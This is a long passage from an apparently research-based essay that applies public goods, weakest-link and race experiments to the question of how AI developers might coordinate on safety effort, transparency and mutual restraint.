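The pledges hardly changed from one row to the next, while the contributions fell by half. The last set of groups would have looked the most committed from their pledges alone. In the two widest ranges, an individual's pledge was practically useless for predicting that person's contribution. The students' questionnaire answers suggest why. They mostly used pledges to signal their intentions when the range was narrow, but to get other people to contribute when it was wide.

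Reducing the uncertainty helped little unless the reduction was large enough. Groups with a range of 140 to 160 contributed about 50% more than groups with a range of 100 to 200, but every one of them still suffered the loss.

In an earlier experiment, in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation. To someone who cares only about the average, a chip that prevents an average loss of €15 is worth as much as one that prevents a loss of exactly €15. Uncertainty about the target, by contrast, matters because it makes each chip less likely to be decisive. Between 100 and 200, an expensive chip was worth €0.20 to each of the ten members and cost €1, so the students were in effect playing an ordinary public goods game with a return of 0.2.

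### A result that did not replicate

Carlsson and colleagues ran very similar games and did not find this collapse. Their groups had a 60% success rate when they knew the target was 150. The average chance of success was 50% when the target could fall between 100 and 200, and 74% when it could fall between 140 and 160. Neither figure differs significantly from 60%.

They point out that their students largely kept their pledges, whereas in the earlier experiment contributions under wide uncertainty were only about half of what people had promised. One possible reason is that Barrett and Dannenberg's participants played five practice rounds with changing partners, where they could see promises broken. The students in Vienna had no such experience.

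Part of the difference also has a simpler explanation, which is that the expensive tokens in Vienna cost €0.50 rather than €1. At that price, the same formula gives a limit of about 33 instead of 15.8, so a range of 140 to 160 is narrow enough for full cooperation to be an equilibrium. The success of those groups therefore fits the theory. The result for 100 to 200 still contradicts it, although cheaper tokens may have made people more generous there too.

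AI developers are probably more like the students who had practised, because they have been reading one another's promises for years. Their costs are also closer to those of the expensive chips than the cheap ones, at least for anything as serious as delaying a model.

According to the research reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage. Telling developers that there is a point of no return may therefore do some good, even if nobody can say where it is.

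### When one careless player is enough

The game in which every member had to give at least 15 tokens is a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution decides the outcome for everyone. Giving more than the lowest contributor does not help avoid the loss, and giving less puts the whole group at risk. A selfish player therefore has a strong reason to match the lowest contribution she expects from the others, as long as it is high enough to help avoid the loss.

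In theory, uncertainty about the required minimum should not stop players from cooperating in this game. Suppose the minimum is between 10 and 20 tokens and everyone else is giving 17. Dropping to 16 saves a player €0.45 but adds one chance in eleven of losing €15, which costs about €1.36 on average. The same reasoning applies at every level, so any common contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium.

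The students did not manage it:

| Required from every member | Average chance of success without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 90% |
| 10 to 20 | 2% | 15% |

When the minimum was between 14 and 16, the chance with pledges was 46%. Average contributions were about the same whether or not the students knew the minimum, so a few people ruined the groups, rather than general selfishness. With the wide range, 5% of students gave nothing, and four groups in ten were certain to fail because somebody gave less than 10.

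Arithmetic explains most of that. If 5% of people give nothing, the chance that a group contains no such person is 60% for a group of ten and 77% for a group of five. The small number of leading AI developers is therefore an advantage, which the experiment doesn't capture.

Pledges helped far more when students knew the exact minimum. With a minimum of 15, everyone who had given less than 15 in the game without pledges pledged more than they had given, and 77% of all students then gave exactly what they had pledged. With a minimum somewhere between 10 and 20, the most common pledge was 20 and the most common contribution was 15. The students always played without pledges first, so some of the improvement might have come from having already thought about the game. But they had seen no results in between, and it is hard to believe that thinking about the game again would alone raise the success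 rate from 30% to 90%.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

AI developers probably do not have a known target for the safety effort needed to avoid a catastrophe. Even climate negotiators, who have decades of research to draw on, lack a precise one. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell attribute the Paris Agreement's two temperature limits to deep uncertainty about where the danger begins. Nobody has a measure for AI comparable to temperature.

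Developers also face a worse kind of uncertainty than laboratory subjects, because the experimenter tells every subject the same range of possible targets, while developers disagree about the range. One company may stop its safety work because it thinks a modest amount is enough and the target has been reached, while another may stop because it thinks the problem is nearly hopeless. Even if each could see exactly what the other was spending, it could still misjudge the other's reason for stopping.

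In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, however, the amount of uncertainty a group can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and the group could tolerate even the widest range in the experiment. An executive who believes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, including her own family, might therefore contribute despite enormous uncertainty. But this depends on which losses the decision-maker counts. A company can't lose more than it has, however much the rest of the world loses, and someone who doubts that a catastrophe will happen will give the loss less weight.

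Experiments can also make a shared danger look easier to avert than it is. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), online players had to contribute an average of six of their ten tokens to prevent a fictional flood, and the experimenters lowered the group's target when someone dropped out. If an AI company withdrew from a safety agreement, the danger would not shrink, so the remaining companies would have to do more to prevent it, or might decide that there was no longer any point in trying.

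How companies' efforts combine also depends on the type of safety work. Each company's published research adds to a shared total, so companies can leave it to one another. The risk that a dangerous system escapes one company's control, or is stolen from the company with the worst security, is much closer to the weakest-link case, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful company.

However, each company can cause an accident of its own, so this isn't a pure weakest-link case. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 35%, so its effort helps even if the other four do nothing. If the other four had already cut their risk to 1%, the same step would reduce the total from 13.5% to 4.9%. In this example, one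 developer's care reduces the total risk by about one and a half times as much when the others are careful too.

This gives a developer some reason to respond to its rivals' safety effort even if it is selfish and expects no future favours. How strong that reason is depends on how much the developer would gain by being first, which the example leaves out.

The weakest-link experiments suggest that developers might do better to agree on a standard than to wait for agreement about where the danger lies. Any common level within the range can hold if everyone expects it, so companies could match a written minimum even if it was somewhat arbitrary. In a game where contributions simply add up, an arbitrary minimum would not hold, because each company would gain by doing a little less. The Vienna students could all propose a number at once, but nobody had the authority to choose one, and a few would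 have ignored it anyway. A minimum standard for AI would need evidence about the company doing the least, and that company would have the least reason to provide it.

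## Does seeing others' contributions make people contribute?

People usually contribute more after seeing someone else contribute, but most give less than the person they saw. The effect is largest when people also learn something new from it about the value of contributing. Some kinds of information make people contribute less.

### Leading by example

In experiments on leading by example, one player contributes first, and the others see the amount before they choose. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game, so selfish followers would still contribute nothing, and a selfish leader who expected this would also contribute nothing.

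In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Gächter and Renner (2014) had 96 students in Erfurt play the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. In half of the groups, a randomly selected member went first in every round, and each follower then guessed what the other two followers would give.

Followers gave more when their leader gave more, even in the last round, when matching could not benefit them later. But groups with a leader contributed 9.64 tokens on average and groups without one contributed 10.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

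Followers' guesses help explain why leaders achieved so little. After the first round, each extra token the leader contributed raised a follower's guess by 0.37 tokens, while each extra token in the others' average contribution in the previous round raised it by 0.52. Leaders therefore had the most influence at the start, before followers had seen one another's behaviour. A leader who began with a low contribution could not easily make up for it later.

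Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leader on average. Everyone receives the same amount from the fund, so leaders earned that much less per round than their followers. By the payoff formula, a leader earned about 24.6 tokens a round, compared with 26.1 for a player in a group without a leader. Gächter and Renner call this the "leader's curse". Leaders reduced their contributions over time.

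The wider evidence is more favourable. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's *Leading-by-example* (2023) pooled individual decisions from 14 experiments, ten of them in Germany, in which groups stayed together and leaders were chosen at random. Players contributed an average of 51% of their tokens in groups with a leader and 38% in groups without one. Adjusted for differences between the experiments, the gain was about 11 percentage points.

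Leaders gave 60% of their tokens and followers 48%. Each follower gave about 0.7 more tokens for each extra token the leader gave. In a game with 20 tokens, the simplest version of this estimate predicts that each follower will give about 1.8 tokens if the leader gives nothing, 8.5 if she gives 10, and 15.3 if she gives all 20.

### Can a selfish player afford to lead?

In the four-player game, the leader loses 0.6 tokens for each token she contributes. If each of the three followers responds by contributing 0.7 tokens, she gets 0.84 back, so she gains 0.24 overall and each follower gains 0.54. The leader can therefore gain from contributing first, even though she earns less than her followers. At this return and group size, she gains as long as each follower adds more than half a token.

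But the estimate of 0.7 may be too high for this purpose. The experimenters selected the leaders at random but let them decide how much to give, and a leader with generous followers probably gives more because of them. In Gächter and Renner's groups, an extra token from the leader raised followers' expectations by only 0.37 tokens. If followers raised their contributions by the same amount, the leader would get back 0.44 tokens in that round, less than the 0.6 she gave up. She would gain only if the higher contributions carried over into later rounds.

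Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that leaders did not cut their contributions any faster than followers did. Contributions fell by about 1.2 percentage points a round in groups without a leader and by about 0.7 points in groups with one, but this difference is no longer significant when a single study is excluded.

Leaders are more effective at raising contributions when they can do more than set an example. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that leaders raised contributions, especially when they could exclude other members. When groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, even though groups with leaders did much better. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that giving leaders the power to reward or punish raised contributions more than having them set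 an example, and that setting an example added nothing when leaders already had such a power.

AI developers who want to lead have little power over their rivals, so they are more like the leaders who could only set an example. They also choose to lead, whereas most of the leaders in these experiments were chosen at random. Volunteers might be more persistent, but rivals may suspect a volunteer of having something to gain.

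### When the leader knows more than the followers

A contribution can also be a signal. If a well-informed player gives up money for something, the others may conclude that it is worth having. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, designed an experiment to separate this effect from reciprocity.

In one experiment, 192 students in Nottingham played in pairs, with a new partner each round. Each student could keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. At 0, contributing benefited no one, and at 60 it earned the contributor more than keeping the money. The dilemma arose at 30, where contributing cost a player 10 pence but gave their partner 30.

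Suppose only the leader knows the value. A follower who can't see what the leader did expects a contribution to return 30 pence, so a selfish follower keeps the 40. If she sees the leader contribute, she can rule out a value of 0, because the leader would gain nothing by contributing at that value. The remaining values average 45 pence, so she expects to earn more by copying the leader. A leader who foresees this will contribute even when the value is 30, since each player earns 60 pence if both contribute and 40 if neither does.

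The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. These are the shares who contributed when the value was 30 pence:

| Who knew the value | Player | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | Leaders | 15% | 75% |
| Only the leader | Followers | 29% | 64% |
| Both players | Leaders | 16% | 27% |
| Both players | Followers | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the value, letting followers see her choice raised total contributions across all three values by about 50%. Followers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals. When both players knew the value, seeing the leader's choice made no significant difference to the total.

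In the last row, more information lowered cooperation. Followers who knew that the value was 30 pence contributed a third of the time when the leader had contributed, and never when she had refused. Since 73% of leaders refused, most followers saw a refusal. When followers couldn't see the leader's choice, 27% of them contributed, perhaps because they hoped that she would too.

Potters and his co-authors conclude that leadership succeeded in their experiment because of signalling, not reciprocity. This probably understates the role of reciprocity in longer relationships. The students in their experiment changed partners every round, while followers in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data stayed with the same group and responded to leaders who had no special information.

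AI developers may resemble the better-informed leader more than they resemble the students in an ordinary public goods game. A developer that has found a dangerous behaviour in its own model knows something its rivals may not. If it then accepts a costly delay, the rivals learn that it takes the danger seriously. But the leader in the experiment knew the value for certain, and a developer may be wrong about the danger. A rival that has studied the same danger and considers it minor is more like the informed followers, two thirds of whom did not copy a contribution.

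### Contributions or earnings?

Players in most public goods games decide at the same time and learn the results afterwards. Experimenters can then choose what to show them. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, compared 71 studies with more than 5,500 participants and estimated how contributions varied with what players saw after each round. The estimates allow for group size and the return:

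| What players saw | Difference in contributions |
|---|---|
| Each member's contribution | 6 percentage points higher |
| The group's total or average contribution | No clear difference |
| Each member's earnings | 12 points lower |
| Their own earnings | No clear difference |

Showing everyone's earnings reduces contributions, which is surprising because players who see all the contributions could work out the earnings themselves. If three players contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth looks like the exception in a list of contributions (20, 20, 20 and 0) but like the winner in a list of earnings (24, 24, 24 and 44). Fiala and Suetens suggest that players may imitate whoever earned the most, or may think more selfishly when they look at earnings.

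These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Only about one in nine of the groups of games compared showed everyone's earnings. But in games with a return below 0.7, the estimated harm from showing earnings was even larger, at 17 to 18 points, and did not depend on the adjustments. The benefit of showing individual contributions is less certain.

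The result for a player's own earnings seems to conflict with Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, in which contributions fell faster when players saw what they had earned. Their experiment is the better evidence here, because almost nine tenths of the games in the comparison showed players their own earnings, leaving few games that didn't to compare them with.

An industry average doesn't show how much each developer contributes. If four developers spend 16, 12, 8 and 4 units on safety, the average is 10, and it stays 10 if the last one spends a few units more and another spends the same amount less. Individual figures let a company show that it is willing to contribute, and let others see that a low average is not everyone's fault. They also expose free riders, which helps only if the others pressure them rather than copy them. Khadjavi, Lange and Nicklisch found that everyone's contributions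 rose in their experiment only when there was both full transparency and the option to punish.

### Seeing contributions as they happen

The delay before players see others' contributions also matters. In Levati and Zultan (2009), *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, 144 students in Jena played in groups of four. Two members of each group had 15 tokens and two had 5, and every token put into a shared fund paid 0.5 to each member. During each three-minute round, players could add tokens one at a time but not take them back. Some groups saw every addition immediately, while others saw the individual contributions only when the round ended.

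Groups with immediate information contributed 24.9 of their 40 tokens on average, compared with 19.8 in the other groups. Players contributed nothing in 3% of cases with immediate information and in 15% without it. The richer members accounted for nearly all of the gain, giving 57% of their tokens instead of 41%. They contributed first in 50 of 72 rounds when others could see the contribution, and in 29 of 72 when others could not.

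Moving in small steps limits what a player can lose. A player who puts in 15 tokens at once loses 7.5 if nobody follows. If she puts in one token and waits, she loses only 0.5 before she finds out whether others will follow. Developers could do the same by extending a testing period a week at a time, or by committing staff in stages, as long as their rivals could see each step soon enough to respond.

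Immediate information slowed the decline without stopping it. Over four rounds, contributions fell from 70% to 47% of the group's tokens with immediate information, and from 62% to 33% without it. In the published version of the study, only about a fifth of the rounds with immediate information showed a statistically clear pattern of players waiting for one another. Some of the difference may therefore have come from being watched, which can make people more generous even if they are not responding to what others do.

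### What happens when players choose what to show?

A real example can still mislead if somebody selected it. Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz (2018), in *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games*, showed players either the highest or the lowest contribution in their group. When players did not know how the experimenters had selected the figure, seeing the highest raised contributions and seeing the lowest reduced them, but which one they saw made no difference if they knew.

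In a second experiment, a group leader decided which example to show the group. A large majority of leaders chose the good example, and half of them told the group that they had selected it. Groups that saw a good example contributed no differently when the leader disclosed the selection, though this might not hold if someone outside the group chose the example.

Players who can prove their own contributions might also reveal them voluntarily, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose again that four developers make safety efforts of 16, 12, 8 and 4, and that each wants its rivals to believe its effort is high so that they will match more. If nobody discloses anything, rivals assume the average of 10, so the first developer gains by publishing its 16. The remaining three average 8, so the second gains by publishing its 12. The last two average 6, so the third gains by publishing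 its 8, and everyone can then work out that the silent developer makes the least effort.

Voluntary disclosure works only if rivals treat silence as a bad sign, but AI companies have other reasons to be silent, such as protecting commercial secrets. If rivals go on assuming 10 for any company that says nothing, the developers at 8 and 4 will stay silent and the rivals will believe that the average is 12. Conditional cooperators might contribute more for a while, but they would have reason to cut back when the true figures came out, and to distrust the next round of disclosures.

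People can choose what to say even more freely than which contributions to show, because they can make a pledge without having contributed anything. In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold game, almost all students kept their pledges when they knew the target, but when it was very uncertain, they pledged just as much and gave far less. Pledges were therefore informative when it was in players' interest to keep them, but nearly useless when players would gain by breaking them.

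### What kind of evidence do AI developers see?

Safety effort becomes visible in several forms, and they correspond to different experiments:

| Evidence | Closest laboratory equivalent | What rivals still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | An announcement | Whether the company will follow it when that becomes expensive |
| Test results released by the developer | A selective disclosure | How other tests went, and how much effort the results took |
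| Delayed release | An observed contribution, and sometimes a signal of danger | Whether safety was the real reason |
| Outside assessment | An observed contribution if the assessor decides what to examine and publish, otherwise a selective disclosure | Whatever lay beyond the assessor's access |

A safety policy is easy to publish, so a rival that publishes a similar one may not have matched any safety effort. A policy is more useful when it contains something outsiders can check later, such as a fixed number of weeks for testing. Rivals have only the announcement at first, but after a release or two they can compare it with what the company did.

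Test results are an imperfect measure of what a developer contributed, since a model might do well because the company spent heavily on safety or because the test was easy. A company that runs twenty tests and publishes the best five shows its rivals good examples without disclosing how it chose them. Rivals who run similar tests will probably guess that it published only its best results, and the first experiment by Irlenbusch and his co-authors suggests that the good examples then lose their advantage. Agreeing on the tests before anyone knows the results would remove much of the problem.

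A delay is more convincing because it costs money, and how convincing it is depends on how much. A company gives up a lot by waiting if its model is ready and ahead of its rivals' models. If the model is unreliable or the company is short of computing power, it may give up almost nothing and still call the delay a safety measure. Rivals also have to know about the delay. A company that quietly postpones a release nobody expected bears the cost of leading without setting an example.

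Outside assessments come closest to showing rivals what players see in an experiment, particularly if embedded evaluators can examine budgets, staffing and unpublished tests. They lose much of this advantage if the company decides which findings to release, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. There may be good reasons for redaction, but rivals can't tell whether the redacted findings were worse than the published ones. An assessor could help by stating what kinds of material the company removed and whether that material would change the conclusion.

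The laboratory results support frequent assessments with comparable figures for each company over an occasional industry average. But AI companies also constantly see their rivals' revenue, user numbers and benchmark rankings, which are the industry's equivalent of earnings in the experiments, and even good assessments would have to compete with these for attention. If Fiala and Suetens's two estimates simply added up, a group that saw everyone's contributions and earnings would still contribute about 6 percentage points less than a group that saw neither.

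## What happens when the players are racing?

In a race, people are more likely to be careless just after a rival has been careless. But copying a rival does little to protect a careful player, who responds one round late and may never make up the lost ground. Formal models suggest that rivals can still keep each other from speeding up if the danger is large enough and they find out quickly when somebody does.

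### A race for £2

The most direct evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and had them play companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned points immediately:

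| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who had played Unsafe and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race kept her points from the rounds, however often she had played Unsafe.

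After every round, players saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk, so a lack of information can't explain any failure to cooperate in this experiment. AI developers can see much less of one another.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would help predict how often she played Unsafe.

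The experimenters later added races with a maximum risk of 10%, where players were significantly more careless. The danger therefore had some effect, but a small one given how much money was at stake. The table gives the average points that two players could expect from always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe. It also compares players' choices from the second round on with the predictions of the experimenters' model of how successful strategies spread, as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

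| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 2% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two careful players could expect to earn almost nine times as much as two careless ones, yet people still played Unsafe more than half the time. At 60%, they were much more careful than the model predicted. The model came close to the real figures only when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for a lot of random behaviour.

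### Do players copy each other?

After both predictions failed, the experimenters looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The strongest predictor was the rival's move in the previous round. For a player who had just played Safe herself, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means her odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. A 50% chance of playing Unsafe, for example, would rise to about 65%.

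The same coefficient means that a rival's Safe move also made a Safe reply more likely. People who played Unsafe in the first round tended to play it later, though this effect was weaker (0.217) and only marginally significant.

Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and got nearly identical coefficients. Using another method, they found that the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the player's own last move for only 6%. Their reanalysis confirms the calculations, but nobody has repeated the experiment with new people.

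The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a weaker result. It allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, and the coefficient for the rival's last move then falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the larger figure may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to the previous round. But the players were strangers matched at random, so a pair would develop a shared tendency mainly because its members reacted to each other. The stricter analysis therefore probably also removes some real copying.

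Players can seem to copy each other when a common cause, such as the level of risk, pushes them in the same direction. Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the race, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was the same model and did the same, so each player's choices seemed to depend heavily on the other's last move, even though neither was responding to the other. The analysis of the human experiment accounts for the risk level, so the risk level can't explain the apparent copying there.

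### Does falling behind make people careless?

The paper's title says that a player's position in the race affects her choice, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for copying. When both players had just played Safe, each step by which a player was behind raised her odds of playing Unsafe by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). That result is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out her first-round choice, and it holds after only one of the four possible combinations of previous choices. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. There is no clear effect in a simpler analysis that assumes position matters equally in every situation.

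These figures may partly hide a real effect. Playing Unsafe moves a player forward, so people who like to play Unsafe tend to take the lead. Pham and colleagues raise this problem with the AI models, and it applies to people too, since the human winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. To isolate how being behind affects play, an experimenter would have to put some players behind at random.

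The payoffs give a trailing player a strong reason to take risks. Suppose eight rounds have passed, both players know the ninth is the last, and the maximum risk is 90%. One player has always played Safe, while the other has played Unsafe once and is half a step ahead.

| Trailing player | Leader | Trailing player expects | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.6 | 99.4 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.2 | 89.4 |
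| Unsafe | Safe | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 9.6 | 89.1 |

The trailing player does better by playing Unsafe whatever the leader does. She has almost nothing to lose, and if the leader plays Safe, she catches up and shares the prize. The leader would earn the most if both played Safe. But if she expects her rival to try to catch up, she has to play Unsafe too, or her expected earnings fall from 89 to 54. So two selfish players would both choose Unsafe, one to catch up and the other to stay ahead, even if neither enjoys risk.

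Other research on contests is consistent with this. In experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when most of the reward went to the winner. The results also depended on the contest's rules and on whether people had won or lost before.

If AI developers behave similarly, a company that has fallen behind will be the hardest to bring into any mutual restraint. The leader has more room to be careful, but it may not dare if its rivals would use the time to overtake it. Some American officials and executives make this argument about China.

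### Why copying fails to protect a careful player

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han reduced behaviour to four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe players never change their move. A Conditionally Safe player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe player starts with Unsafe and then copies in the same way. The last two strategies are versions of tit-for-tat. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette for the claim that tit-for-tat is among the strategies that best describe how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The survey also found that attitudes to risk are a poor predictor of who cooperates.

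In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copying works because it soon punishes a player who defects. In the race, the defector may by then have gained a lead that the copier can't overcome. In a nine-round race, two Conditionally Safe players play Safe throughout, so each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize.

Now suppose one of them opens with Unsafe and then copies. In the second round each copies the other's first move, so she plays Safe and her rival plays Unsafe. They keep alternating until the end. She plays Unsafe five times and her rival four times, so she wins by half a step.

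| Player | Points from rounds | Prize | Expected total, 60% maximum risk | Expected total, 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two Conditionally Safe players | 9 | 50 | 59 | 59 |
| Opens Unsafe, then copies | 14.4 | 100 | 76.3 | 57.2 |
| Her Conditionally Safe rival | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The player's chance of a setback is five ninths of the maximum, which is 33% when the maximum is 60% and 50% when it is 90%. Opening with Unsafe is therefore worthwhile when the maximum is 60%, but not quite when it is 90%.

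However, a nine-round race favours her. In a race with an even number of rounds, both players make the same number of Unsafe moves and tie. After ten rounds, she would expect only 45.5 points at a maximum risk of 60%, compared with 60 if both had played Safe throughout. Averaged over all possible race lengths, opening with Unsafe earns 61.6 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 46.6 at 90%, compared with 59 if both play Safe throughout. This agrees with the paper's supplement, where two Conditionally Safe players are in equilibrium at 90% but not at 60%.

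At 60%, the temptation is only 2.6 points, or about 5 pence. Giving in to it cuts the rival's expected earnings from 59 points to about 27. Even a mild dislike of earning more than other people would outweigh a gain that small, which may be one reason players were more careful at 60% than the model predicted.

Always Safe does worse than copying. A rival facing a player who is certain to stay careful can play Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the rival would expect 99 points instead of 59. A competitor that was only slightly less careful could beat a developer that promised to be careful whatever its rivals did. The promise would be less risky for the developer if being slightly behind did it little harm.

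### How far the game resembles AI development

Two features of the payoffs limit what the experiment can show about cooperation. The first is that players earn 2 points a round if both play Unsafe and only 1 if both play Safe, so without the setback there would be no dilemma. By the paper's calculation, two Safe players do better than two Unsafe players only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. In the races with a 10% maximum, two players who agreed on a plan would have chosen Unsafe, so playing it was not a failure to cooperate.

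The other feature matters more. A careless player slightly reduces her rival's points and may take the prize, but the setback affects only her, and a player who loses the race avoids it altogether. When the maximum risk is 90% and an Always Unsafe player meets a Conditionally Safe one, the Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind for the whole race and loses, but can expect 16.6 points to the winner's 11.8.

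An AI catastrophe would also hit the companies in second and third place. Players facing that risk would have a reason to worry about a careless rival and might try harder to hold it back. Or they might give up on that and race, since staying behind would no longer protect them. We can't learn from the experiment which they would do, because no player in it could cause a disaster that hit the others.

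The participants were also ordinary internet users playing for a couple of pounds. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and 44% of those in the analysis were from South Africa. AI companies would have better advice, but a rival's last move may influence players even when they understand the payoffs.

### Short races and long ones

A longer race gives reciprocity more time to work. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who imitate whichever strategies earn the most. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival. Developers who skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and they may lose a round's income if caught.

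The outcome depends on how the final prize compares with the income earned during the race. In the model, the prize is worth 10,000 and the developers share an income of 4 each round. The prize averages 100 a round if the race takes 100 rounds, so the income hardly matters, but if the race takes a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 a round, far less than the income.

When the race was short, Always Unsafe took over the population unless the risk of a setback was very high, even when other developers could copy their rivals. A careless developer gets ahead before the copier reacts and still collects the prize, while the retaliation costs it only a little income. In a long race, income is most of what a developer can lose, and the careful and copying strategies did better. Retaliation can't fully explain this, because developers who were always careful did well too, and they never retaliated.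 Careless developers also had much more accumulated income to lose in a setback when the race was long.

In short races, the group does better with precautions once the risk of a setback is above 33%. If everyone is careless, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, so carelessness is better for the group only when the chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1/1.5, or 67%.

Only a much higher risk would deter an individual developer from being careless. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, which is three times as much on average, and it finishes 1.5 times as fast. Carelessness is therefore 4.5 times as profitable before allowing for setbacks, and it remains the better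 choice until the risk is above 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.

This range gets wider with more than two developers because, as Han and colleagues explain, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, who then wins. A single free rider in a public goods game lowers what the others receive and may discourage them, but a single careless developer in a short race takes the whole prize.

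The experiment was a short race in this sense. Its prize of 100 points came to about 11 points a round, far more than the 2.4 points a player could earn from any one move. AI development has features of both kinds of race. Companies earn revenue from each model they release, and most expect to release many more. But a company is in effect running a short race if it thinks the first developer to build a superhuman system will gain a permanent advantage. Rivals with the same technology and customers could disagree about this, in which case only some of them would find reciprocity worthwhile.

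### When can rivals stop in time?

In two models from 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh replace the final prize with profits that continue as long as no disaster happens. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to avoid one.

The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race has a limit. At some point the technology becomes so dangerous that a firm wouldn't want to go on even if its rival had stopped. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Competition can still push the technology further than a firm without rivals would have taken it.

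A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped can remove this limit. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's progress keeps adding to the danger. If noticing takes too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, so both may race until disaster strikes. In one of the paper's examples, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, but the firms can still race forever if the delay is long enough.

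Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that better information can then worsen outcomes before it improves them. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. If each would be slow to learn whether the other had stopped, waiting for confirmation would be dangerous, so both might as well keep to the plan. If they would learn sooner, waiting is less dangerous. Each firm is then tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop, and the plan fails. If they would learn sooner still, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will follow almost at once.

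Here is how this works out in the same example when each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units of time | Stopping together, or racing forever |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 | Only racing forever |
| Less than about 0.6 | One firm stopping first and the other following |

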